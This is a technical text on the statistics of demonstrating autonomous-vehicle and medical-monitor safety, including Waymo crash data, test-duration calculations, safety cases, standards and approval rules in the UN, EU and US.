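### How long a test without failures must last

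If failures occur at a constant rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-rt}$. To show that the rate is below a limit $r$, engineers choose a test so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing without a failure:

$$e^{-rt} = 0.05, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

If no failure occurs in that time, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $r$. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above $r$ would pass such a test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that the system is safe.

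Showing that a system meets the European Commission's indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths an hour therefore requires 30 million hours without a death. Showing that it meets the ASIL D hardware target of $10^{-8}$ requires 300 million hours without a violation of the safety goal. A hundred cars driving day and night accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so they would need 34 years for the first test and 342 years for the second.

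A single failure makes the test much longer.

| Failures during the test | Hours needed for $10^{-7}$ | Hours needed for $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 300 million |
| 1 | 47 million | 474 million |
| 2 | 63 million | 630 million |
| 3 | 78 million | 775 million |

If one person dies during a 30-million-hour test, the engineers can claim only that the rate is below $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. They have to decide before the test how many failures to allow. If they could extend the test after each failure until the system passed, a system over the limit would have more than one chance to pass.

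A good system can also fail the test. A car with half the permitted death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death, and even a car with a tenth of the permitted rate has only a 74% chance. Allowing one death in 47 million hours raises the second car's chance of passing to 92%, but makes the test over 50% longer.

### The 2016 calculation of 275 million miles

The best-known application of this reasoning to driverless cars dates from 2016, when Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to match human drivers. They worked in miles instead of hours. If $R$ is the chance of getting through a mile without a failure and $C$ is the desired confidence, the number of failure-free miles is

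$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour (40 km/h) around the clock would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which the cars would be involved in about 96 deaths. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that manufacturers could not show by test-driving alone that their cars were safe enough to release. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

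### The record of Waymo's fleet

Waymo, the successor to Google's project, has driven almost the minimum distance in that calculation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

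| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

Some of the counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human crash rate as exactly known, even though it is the less certain number. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human rate to include the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

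The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, independently compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). The researchers read the description of each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than correcting the human figures. They counted 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The judgement is subjective, but they included doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's rate.

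The human crash rate depends heavily on the comparison group. For San Francisco, Waymo gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the area covered, because Waymo gives more weight to dense districts, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in both comparisons, by 90% and 76% respectively.

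*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports. The study covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent car models. The age of the human drivers' cars therefore does not explain most of the difference.

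### What the critics dispute

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected researchers' objections when the fleet had driven 127 million miles. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, pointed out that the cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Both comparisons exclude freeway driving by humans too, so his objection limits where the results apply but does not refute them.

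Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles empty, so fewer people are inside to get hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes they studied were empty, and that crashes involving empty cars were less likely to injure anyone. Driving empty lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better. But airbags also open in empty cars, and crashes in which an airbag opened were down by the same 82% as injury crashes, so empty seats probably explain little of the difference.

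Average drivers include those who are drunk or distracted, so a comparison with them does not show that the car drives as well as a competent and careful person. Other groups may be harder to beat. The group Impact NYC claims that Waymo cars have more crashes with a serious injury or death than New York's for-hire drivers, according to Miller, who writes the transport newsletter Changing Lanes and rejects the claim. Waymo notes that there are no public crash and mileage data for ride-hailing drivers that would allow a reliable comparison across many outcomes.

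Other driverless fleets are much harder to assess because their operators publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types among all operators that report to the American road safety agency. This can show that a fleet has an unusually large share of one type of crash, but not how often it crashes.

### Why the record does not settle the death rate

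Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo's death rate reliably with the American average. Waymo cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by 127 million miles, though Zipper notes that they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that this death rate is higher than the American average of about one per 80 million miles.

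That calculation makes Waymo look worse than it should. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure counts one death against the miles of both cars, but Waymo's figure counts it against only the Waymo car's miles. Teoh and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every vehicle in a fatal crash, which gives about 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles for human drivers in Waymo's areas. Waymo had two such vehicles in 127 million miles, or 1.6 per 100 million, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 5.7. Its true rate could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth of the human rate to more than double it.

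At the human rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would lead to about six fatal crashes. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, Waymo could have been involved in at most one fatal crash over that distance, but it had already been involved in more than one by 127 million miles. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. The European figure requires 30 million hours of driving, and at an average speed of 25 to 40 km/h, the fleet has driven only 11 to 17 million.

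The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answers Zipper by pointing to Waymo's serious-injury rate, which is about a tenth of human drivers' rate. The evidence supports The Argument on injuries, at least for Waymo's current cities and types of road, but Zipper is still right about deaths. Waymo itself says it does not have enough miles to compare fatal crashes alone.

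Some other outcomes, such as crashes with pedestrians, became measurable only recently. In the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, there was one reportable crash with a pedestrian, and the interval ran from 97% fewer such crashes than human drivers to 69% more. Five times as many miles were enough to show a clear reduction. But this result describes the whole car, including its lidar, planning software and remote staff. A camera network could miss many pedestrians without raising the crash rate if the lidar detected them, so crash statistics are weak evidence about the network alone.

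### Sample sizes for medical accuracy

For a heart monitor, the limit is usually a share of patients rather than a rate per hour, but the formula that Kalra and Paddock used still applies. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 95%, a study with no misses needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

or 59 patients who have the disorder. If the monitor misses one patient, the study needs 93, and if it misses two, 124. To show sensitivity above 99%, the study needs 299 patients and no misses. As with the cars, a good monitor may fail. One with a true sensitivity of 97% has only a 17% chance of detecting all 59 cases.

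If 0.5% of the intended users have atrial fibrillation, the manufacturer has to examine about 11,800 of them to find 59 patients with the condition. Recruiting at a heart clinic is far quicker, but clinic patients tend to have longer and more obvious episodes, which the monitor may detect more easily.

A result for all patients is weak evidence about a small group. Suppose 6 of the 59 patients have dark skin and the monitor detects all six cases. The lower bound on sensitivity for this group is $0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.61$, so the monitor might miss more than a third of such patients. Showing 95% sensitivity separately in each of six skin-tone groups takes 59 cases in each, or 354 in total.

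Repeated readings from the same person can make a small study look large. Suppose ten patients each provide 100 recordings of atrial fibrillation and the monitor recognises all 1,000. If the recordings were independent, sensitivity would be above 99.7%. But a patient whose heart signal has an unusual shape may cause an error in nearly every recording, and ten patients may include nobody like that. Statisticians estimate the effective number of recordings as

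$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the total number of recordings, $m$ is the number per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same patient. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,000 recordings are worth about 20, which shows only that sensitivity is above roughly 86%. Camera frames have the same problem. The 108,000 frames from an hour of driving may contain only a few dozen different pedestrians.

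### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Milder outcomes are more common, so engineers can measure them sooner. Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard made this point in a mailing-list post, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Bishop, 2016), soon after Kalra and Paddock's report appeared. He argued for counting crashes, because a hundred cars could drive the necessary million miles in a year. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags would still prevent many crashes in a driverless car from becoming fatal.

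The argument assumes that the same share of crashes is fatal whether or not a person drives. If a driverless car crashed 80% less often but its crashes were ten times as likely to kill, it would cause twice as many deaths. Liu suspects that passengers in driverless taxis are less likely to wear seat belts. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, five of the 33 occupied Waymo cars had at least one unbelted passenger. A driverless car may also cause further harm after a crash. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) as it drove to the kerb.

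Waymo's figures so far suggest that its crashes are milder than those of human drivers, since crashes with serious injuries or deaths have fallen by more than injury crashes in general. This makes a high death rate less likely. But a small number of high-speed crashes could change that conclusion, and Waymo has driven few miles on freeways.

Engineers can count the pedestrian detector's lapses instead of crashes. In the earlier example, one lapse in 1,000 was fatal, so the permitted rate was $10^{-5}$ lapses an hour. Showing that the detector meets this rate takes 300,000 hours without a lapse, or about four months for a hundred cars driving day and night. But if one lapse in 100 were actually fatal, a car that passed this test could still cause ten times as many deaths as the limit allows.

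### Simulation and accelerated tests

A car spends most of its time in situations where little can go wrong, so an accelerated test leaves most of them out and concentrates on the dangerous ones. Suppose that a pedestrian steps in front of a car once every 100 hours and that fatal failures in this situation must stay below $10^{-7}$ an hour. The car may then fail in at most one of 100,000 such events, which engineers can show by simulating 300,000 events without a failure. Many computers working in parallel could run these simulations in days, whereas a single car would need 30 million hours on the road to encounter as many events.

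This approach assumes the simulated pedestrians resemble real ones and engineers know how often each situation arises. If 1% of real pedestrians behave in a way the simulation doesn't include, and the car fails in half of these cases, it fails in one event out of 200. That is 500 times the permitted rate, and simulating more events of the same kind would not reveal it.

Neutron beams are a more reliable way to accelerate a test, because a fast neutron affects a chip in much the same way in a beam as on the street, and physicists know how many times more neutrons the beam delivers. Engineers have no similar factor for converting the failure rate in tests with unusual pedestrians into a failure rate on the street.

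Simulation is most convincing when it shows that a system is unsafe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills examined and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. But when a simulation puts a car's crash rate slightly below the limit, a small error could hide that the true rate is above it.

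Engineers often take their scenarios from human crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is partly to be expected, since software does not drive drunk or text while driving. The reconstructions also contain no crash that only a driverless car would cause. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the accidents and disengagements of automated vehicles happen in situations that are routine for people. If that is right, a scenario library built from human crashes leaves out most of the situations that are difficult for the software.

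Engineers can check a simulation by repeating some of its scenarios on a test track and comparing how the car behaves, although this covers only the scenarios they repeat. If the detector recognises a simulated pedestrian at 60 metres but a real one only at 40, they have to correct the simulation before relying on its results.

### Prior evidence and component rates

A Bayesian calculation lets engineers include what they knew before the test. They assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then update these probabilities with the test result. Suppose they assume the car is either good, with a failure rate of $10^{-8}$ an hour, or bad, with a rate of $10^{-6}$. If they start with a 10% chance that the car is bad, a million failure-free hours reduce it to 4%. If they start with a 50% chance, the same test reduces it to 27%, and they need three million failure-free hours to get below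 5%.

Either result takes far fewer hours than the 30 million needed without a prior. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that the rate cannot lie between the two values. A car with a rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, twice the European figure, would have an 82% chance of completing the million hours without a failure, but the calculation assigns that rate a probability of zero. Engineers should therefore repeat the calculation with several priors, including one a sceptic would choose, and report how much the answer changes.

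Engineers can also reduce testing by measuring components separately and combining their failure rates. If a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Engineers can then check each detector with about 3,000 pedestrians instead of the pair with three million. But a shared cause makes joint failures more frequent than independence would imply, as fog does for the two detectors and a shared power supply does for two accelerators. Component rates also leave out failures that arise between components, such as those caused by the Zio AT monitor's transmission limit.

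### Carrying evidence across updates

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but manufacturers retrain networks and replace chips. How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on the change.

| Change | Evidence that may still apply | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Fault rate of the chip | Accuracy, and the share of faults that change a decision |
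| New compiler | Fault rate of the chip | Accuracy, timing, and the share of faults that change a decision |
| New chip | Accuracy, if the outputs are identical | Fault rate, protections and timing |

Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because new software can make a previously safe car dangerous. Even small changes can have large effects, and one network in the Coral test lost 25 percentage points of accuracy when Vergani and colleagues compiled it for the chip. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. According to Zipper, Missy Cummings of George Mason University suggested that a flawed update might be the cause, and Waymo did not directly address the suggestion.

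Waymo pools crashes from all its releases, arguing that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for each and that most of the miles are recent anyway. Researchers also pool data from several manufacturers when they study features such as automatic braking. Teoh and colleagues add some support for pooling across releases, because studies published in 2017, 2024 and 2026 found crash rates 64%, 55% and 68% below those of human drivers, which suggests that years of updates have not made the cars less safe.

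A series of safe updates is evidence about the process that produced them, but it has the same statistical limits as a series of operating hours without a failure. If 50 major updates have all been safe, the zero-failure bound still allows up to about 6% of updates to be dangerous.

How much evidence a company loses by restarting its count of miles after an update depends on the size of its fleet. Waymo's total grew by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million a month. In 17 million miles, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 11, so a month is enough to check whether a new release still has fewer injury crashes. Only 0.4 deaths would be expected over that distance at the human rate, so Waymo could not draw any conclusion about deaths if it restarted the count every month. A small company with a hundred cars could not establish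 even the injury rate before its next update.

Such a check also comes too late for anyone hurt in that month. Companies can limit the harm by first releasing an update to a few cars or by putting a person back in the car. When Waymo began using a new car model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, in July 2026, it first drove the cars with a specialist on board, although the same generation of its driving system was already in use. This seems a sensible compromise between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a more formal compromise for insurance, which gives past experience less weight when operating conditions have changed.

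Before releasing an update, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every difference. If no decision changes across 30 million camera frames, and the frames are independent, the new version changes fewer than one decision in ten million. At 30 frames per second, that could still mean one changed decision every 93 hours, though a change in a single frame is usually harmless. The comparison is most useful for a new compiler or chip, where outputs should be nearly identical. A retrained network gives slightly different outputs for almost every frame, so engineers have to concentrate on pedestrians that only the new version misses.

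Recordings are better evidence for a heart monitor than for a car. The monitor's output does not change the heartbeat, so the manufacturer can test every new version on stored signals that doctors have already labeled with a diagnosis. If a new version of the car's software braked earlier than the old one, the cameras would capture different images from that moment on, and the recording doesn't contain them.

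Testing several versions on the same patients makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. A monitor with exactly 95% sensitivity has about a 5% chance of detecting all 59 cases. If engineers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%, assuming that the versions make independent mistakes. The manufacturer should therefore set aside some patients' recordings that the developers never see and use them only to test the final version.

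## Approving and supervising automated driving systems

The evidence that a pedestrian detector is safe is divided among several companies. The chip maker knows how often the accelerator fails, the system supplier knows how the network performs on it, and the carmaker knows how fast the car drives and how hard it can brake. The carmaker has to combine this evidence into a safety case for the whole vehicle. In Europe a public authority examines that case before the first sale, while in the United States the federal authorities mostly intervene after sales begin.

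### Duties along the supply chain

A chip maker usually develops an accelerator before it knows which cars will use it. In ISO 26262, such a part is a "safety element out of context". The chip maker imagines a typical vehicle, derives the chip's safety requirements from it, and lists its assumptions of use in a safety manual. One common assumption is that other software will read the chip's error signals and respond within a certain time. Companies that use the chip must check that each assumption is true of their design.

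| Company | Main duties | What it cannot judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Fault rates, built-in protections, safety manual | Whether its assumptions fit the car |
| System supplier | Network, compiled software, response to the chip's error signals | How the car brakes and where it drives |
| Carmaker | Hazards, safety goals, operational design domain, safety case | Details that suppliers keep secret |
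| Operator | Maintenance, remote staff, incident reports | Why the software made a mistake |

ISO 26262 requires companies that share development work to write down who performs each task and which documents they exchange. The carmaker must still make sure that the tasks together produce a safe vehicle. Under the European Commission's March 2026 amendment, the manufacturer must make arrangements, such as contracts, so that its safety management also covers suppliers and service providers.

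Regulators may eventually divide the approval as well. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which collects papers from international negotiations on vehicle rules, summarises a British paper on approving a driving system separately from the car. Authorities would then not have to repeat the whole assessment for every car model that uses the system. According to the paper, however, the requirements are hard to split, suppliers might withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear. Each car would still need its own checks, because assumptions that hold for one vehicle can be wrong for another.

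### An assumption that fails at integration

Suppose the safety manual for the accelerator in the earlier failure-rate budget includes the assumption that a fault may last up to 0.5 seconds. The chip tests its logic every 0.3 seconds, and the supplier's software needs 0.1 seconds to respond, so a permanent fault that the test finds is handled within 0.4 seconds. If all the dangerous logic faults are permanent and the test finds 90% of them, the remaining failure rate is the 4.2 FIT calculated earlier.

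The carmaker then analyses a case in which a pedestrian steps out 1.5 seconds ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. Here the car can tolerate a fault for only 0.32 seconds, so the self-test may find it too late. If the carmaker cautiously assumes that the test catches no faults in time, the rate for the same chip returns to 13.2 FIT, which exceeds the 10 FIT allowed for the whole safety goal.

The supplier could run the self-test every 0.2 seconds, which would shorten the longest fault to 0.3 seconds but increase the computing time for testing by 50%. Alternatively, the carmaker could limit the car to 30 km/h. The car would then stop sooner and could tolerate a fault of about 0.56 seconds if the pedestrian still stepped out 1.5 seconds ahead. Both remedies are much cheaper if the companies compare their timing assumptions before they finish the design.

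### What a chip's ASIL certificate establishes

Chip makers often advertise an ASIL certificate from a private testing company, although ISO 26262 does not require one. The certificate is evidence that the chip maker followed a suitable development process and that the chip meets the hardware targets if the assumptions of use hold. A chip developed under a process fit for ASIL D may have only enough protection to meet the ASIL B hardware targets, so a buyer should ask whether the letter on the certificate refers to the process, the hardware or both.

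A chip's ASIL D certificate is not evidence that the network running on it detects pedestrians. A network that misses people in wheelchairs will still miss them on a certified chip. The network may also lose accuracy when the supplier compiles it for the chip, or run too slowly when the chip is hot.

### How the standards divide the work

Several standards cover the problems that a chip certificate leaves out.

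| Document | Edition | Subject | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | A stuck bit hides a pedestrian |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Performance insufficiency and foreseeable misuse | The network misses a person in dark clothes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | AI elements in road vehicles | Either of these problems, if it arises in the network |
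| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous products | The argument that the whole car is safe enough |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | First, 2024 | AI and functional safety in any industry | General methods for using a network in a safety function |

ISO/PAS 8800 overlaps with the two older car standards. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. It focuses on machine learning but does not give details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so engineers still have to decide, for example, how many faults to inject and where. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

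UL 4600 is an American standard that Koopman, one of the critics of Waymo's crash statistics, helped to write. It lists the topics a safety case should address but sets no pass mark for the vehicle. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it is informational and contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

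Dividing the work this way can cause both teams to miss the same failure. Suppose a fault lowers a distant pedestrian's score to just below the detector's threshold, as in the earlier example at dusk. The hardware team may have classed the fault as harmless because it changes scores only slightly, while the team testing the network assumed the hardware worked correctly, so neither counted the missed pedestrian. To catch such cases, engineers can inject faults while the network processes difficult images, including ones with people it only just detects.

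### A short safety case for the pedestrian detector

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it and evidence supporting the argument. For the driverless car, the main claim might be that missed pedestrians cause at most $10^{-8}$ deaths per hour in city traffic at up to 40 km/h, by day and night, in rain of up to 4 millimetres per hour. The engineers then support this claim with narrower ones.

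| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failures violate the safety goal at less than 10 FIT | Protections control most dangerous faults in time | Failure-rate analysis, neutron-beam tests, fault injection, measured response times |
| On sound hardware, the detector has at most $10^{-5}$ lapses an hour | A detector with more lapses would probably have shown one in testing | 300,000 hours of driving without a lapse, checked against lidar and human labels |
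| The car contains the network that the engineers tested | The weights, compiler and chip are the same | Software records, accuracy and timing on the final chip |
| The car stops relying on the detector when conditions become too bad | Monitors notice heavy rain or a dirty lens early enough | Track tests with artificial rain and dirt |
| The company will notice if a claim stops being true | It compares results from the road with the assumptions | Monitoring plan, named staff, limits that trigger action |

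The limit on lapses and the 300,000 hours come from the earlier example, in which one lapse in 1,000 was fatal.

An assessor should ask how those hours divide between day and night. Suppose only 6,000 of them were at night. For night driving alone, the upper limit on the rate of lapses is then

$$\frac{\ln 20}{6{,}000} \approx 5 \times 10^{-4}\ \text{per hour},$$

or 50 times the permitted rate. If the taxi does a third of its driving at night, lapses at night alone could put its overall rate at about 17 times the limit. This is a serious gap, because the five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested did worst at night. The carmaker can collect far more evidence at night or restrict the claim, and the car, to daylight.

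### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

Many countries use type approval, in which an authority examines a new vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, voted separately to adopt a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the drafts, explains why there are two. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as the EU's members and Japan, and they recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides how to put it into national law.

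The binding version is UN Regulation No. 185, and the template is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object to the binding version, in a notice dated 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of roughly one month, which does not fit this procedure. In CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an official of the UN working party that drafted the rules also gives January 2027.

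The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task in at least some conditions, including systems that rely on a person to take over on request. GlobalAutoRegs lists cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles among the vehicles covered. The main duties follow, with examples of what they could mean for the pedestrian detector.

| Duty | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety management that auditors have examined | A procedure for retraining the network and checking suppliers' assumptions |
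| Credible testing | Proof that the detector recognises simulated and real pedestrians at similar distances |
| A safety case | The claims, arguments and evidence in the previous table |
| Monitoring and reporting in service | Reports of dangerous near misses as well as crashes |
| Data storage | Records that show what the car did before an incident |

The manufacturer has to show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The rules contain few fixed pass marks, so much depends on how the manufacturer interprets this standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal for the guidance that would have the manufacturer explain its interpretation. The proposal would allow both comparison with a model driver and methods based on good driving behaviour.

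Whether an automated car passes could depend on whether the test compares its reactions with a model driver's or assesses its behaviour. Suppose the model driver reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². From 40 km/h, this driver needs about 21 metres to stop. The automated car needs only 13, so it could detect a pedestrian half a second late and still stop sooner than the model driver. But a careful driver might slow to 25 km/h beside a row of parked vans, in case a child runs out. If the automated car passes the vans at 40 km/h, it could pass the comparison of reactions and fail the assessment of behaviour.

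Authorities will also have to interpret the rules before the guidance is final. The body drafting the guidance planned to submit it in November 2026 for adoption in March 2027, about two months after the regulation takes effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes an earlier version, which covers confirmatory tests and the thresholds at which manufacturers must report an incident. In September 2026, the United Kingdom listed inconsistencies in the regulation. Some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Two authorities could therefore examine the same system differently, although other countries would have to recognise either approval.

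### Approval in the European Union

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Like the UN rules, they require safety management and reports on vehicles in use. The recitals of the 2022 regulation, on EUR-Lex, also mention parameters for the traffic scenarios and criteria for judging simulation results. The regulation is more specific than a general duty to drive carefully; for example, its braking assumptions made it possible to calculate how long the pedestrian detector could fail.

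The main restriction under the small-series scheme is that a manufacturer may register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year in the whole EU. At that rate, a manufacturer using a single type would need two years to build a fleet the size of Waymo's, which had about 3,000 cars in February 2026.

The March 2026 amendment prepares to lift this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed. The European Commission's reasons are that the technology is ready for large-scale production and that UN rules now cover the steering and braking of cars that people can also drive. To qualify, parking systems have to meet additional safety requirements and pass selected test scenarios. Starting with parking is sensible because a car at walking pace can stop within about a metre. Valet parking provides little evidence about the safety of automated taxis in city traffic,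 and the limit of 1,500 still applies to such taxis. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to incorporate the new UN Regulation soon after its adoption.

### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards, investigates possible defects and can order recalls. No federal standard yet specifies how well an automated system must drive, although states such as California require permits.

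A manufacturer needs a federal exemption in advance if its vehicle does not meet an existing standard, such as by having no brake pedal. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new way of granting exemptions, in which the agency first permits limited operation and can later widen or change the conditions as the system develops. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, the robotaxi maker Zoox received an exemption in July 2026 for 2,500 vehicles over two years, under closer supervision by the agency.

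NHTSA has also begun work on a performance standard for automated driving. American law requires such a standard to be practicable and objective, with tests that let a manufacturer check whether its vehicle complies. That requirement may be hard to reconcile with a safety case, which an assessor has to judge. The United States voted for the UN template in June, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country can choose to incorporate only parts of it, or tell the UN forum in writing why it cannot incorporate it at all.

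Until a standard exists, NHTSA offers voluntary guidance, most recently from 2017. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announces a replacement that the agency will publish in draft, chapter by chapter. The public can comment until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend the period. The proposed chapter topics include safety cases, testing, remote assistance, roadworks and monitoring after deployment. A manufacturer that ignored the final guidance would not break a federal rule, but NHTSA could still investigate its cars for defects.

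### Two problems that appeared on the road

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, according to an NHTSA announcement reported in Tuoi Tre News' *Waymo to recall over 3,800 robotaxis* (2026). ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that this had happened several times in San Francisco and Phoenix, and that all the recalled cars had the problem. The cause was almost certainly in the software, because a random hardware fault would affect only individual cars.

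It is less clear whether perception or planning failed. ABC7 Los Angeles describes software that could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures, which points to a perception failure. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars drove past signs announcing the closures. A car could also do this if its network detected the signs but its planning software did not treat the ramp as closed.

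Incidents in traffic revealed the problem. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California had barred Waymo from its freeways days before the recall. The state's motor vehicle department said that three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and that a fourth had tried to pass a police car holding back traffic. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, so crash statistics alone would not have revealed it.

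The other case is Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025, which followed incidents in Atlanta and Austin. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents occurred after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the corrected software.

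These later incidents show that the problem continued after the correction. They do not prove that the correction had no effect, because the period after it was long and the fleet was growing. A hardware fault is again an unlikely explanation for similar mistakes in two cities. The public accounts do not establish whether the cars failed to recognise the buses or recognised them and chose the wrong action. Incorrect information from a remote worker contributed in at least one case, as the senator's report on remote staff noted.

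### What reporting can and cannot reveal

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Before this requirement, the agency often learned of crashes from the press or the police. Between June and the end of 2025, it received 517 reports for automated driving systems and 787 for cars in which a driver supervises the system. By July 2026, its discussions with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

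Reports of near misses can give an earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study that looked for warning signs in recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a random crash was compared with a random normal drive, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). But the recordings came from human drivers, and this measure may miss an automated car that drives into a construction zone while keeping a safe distance from everything around it.

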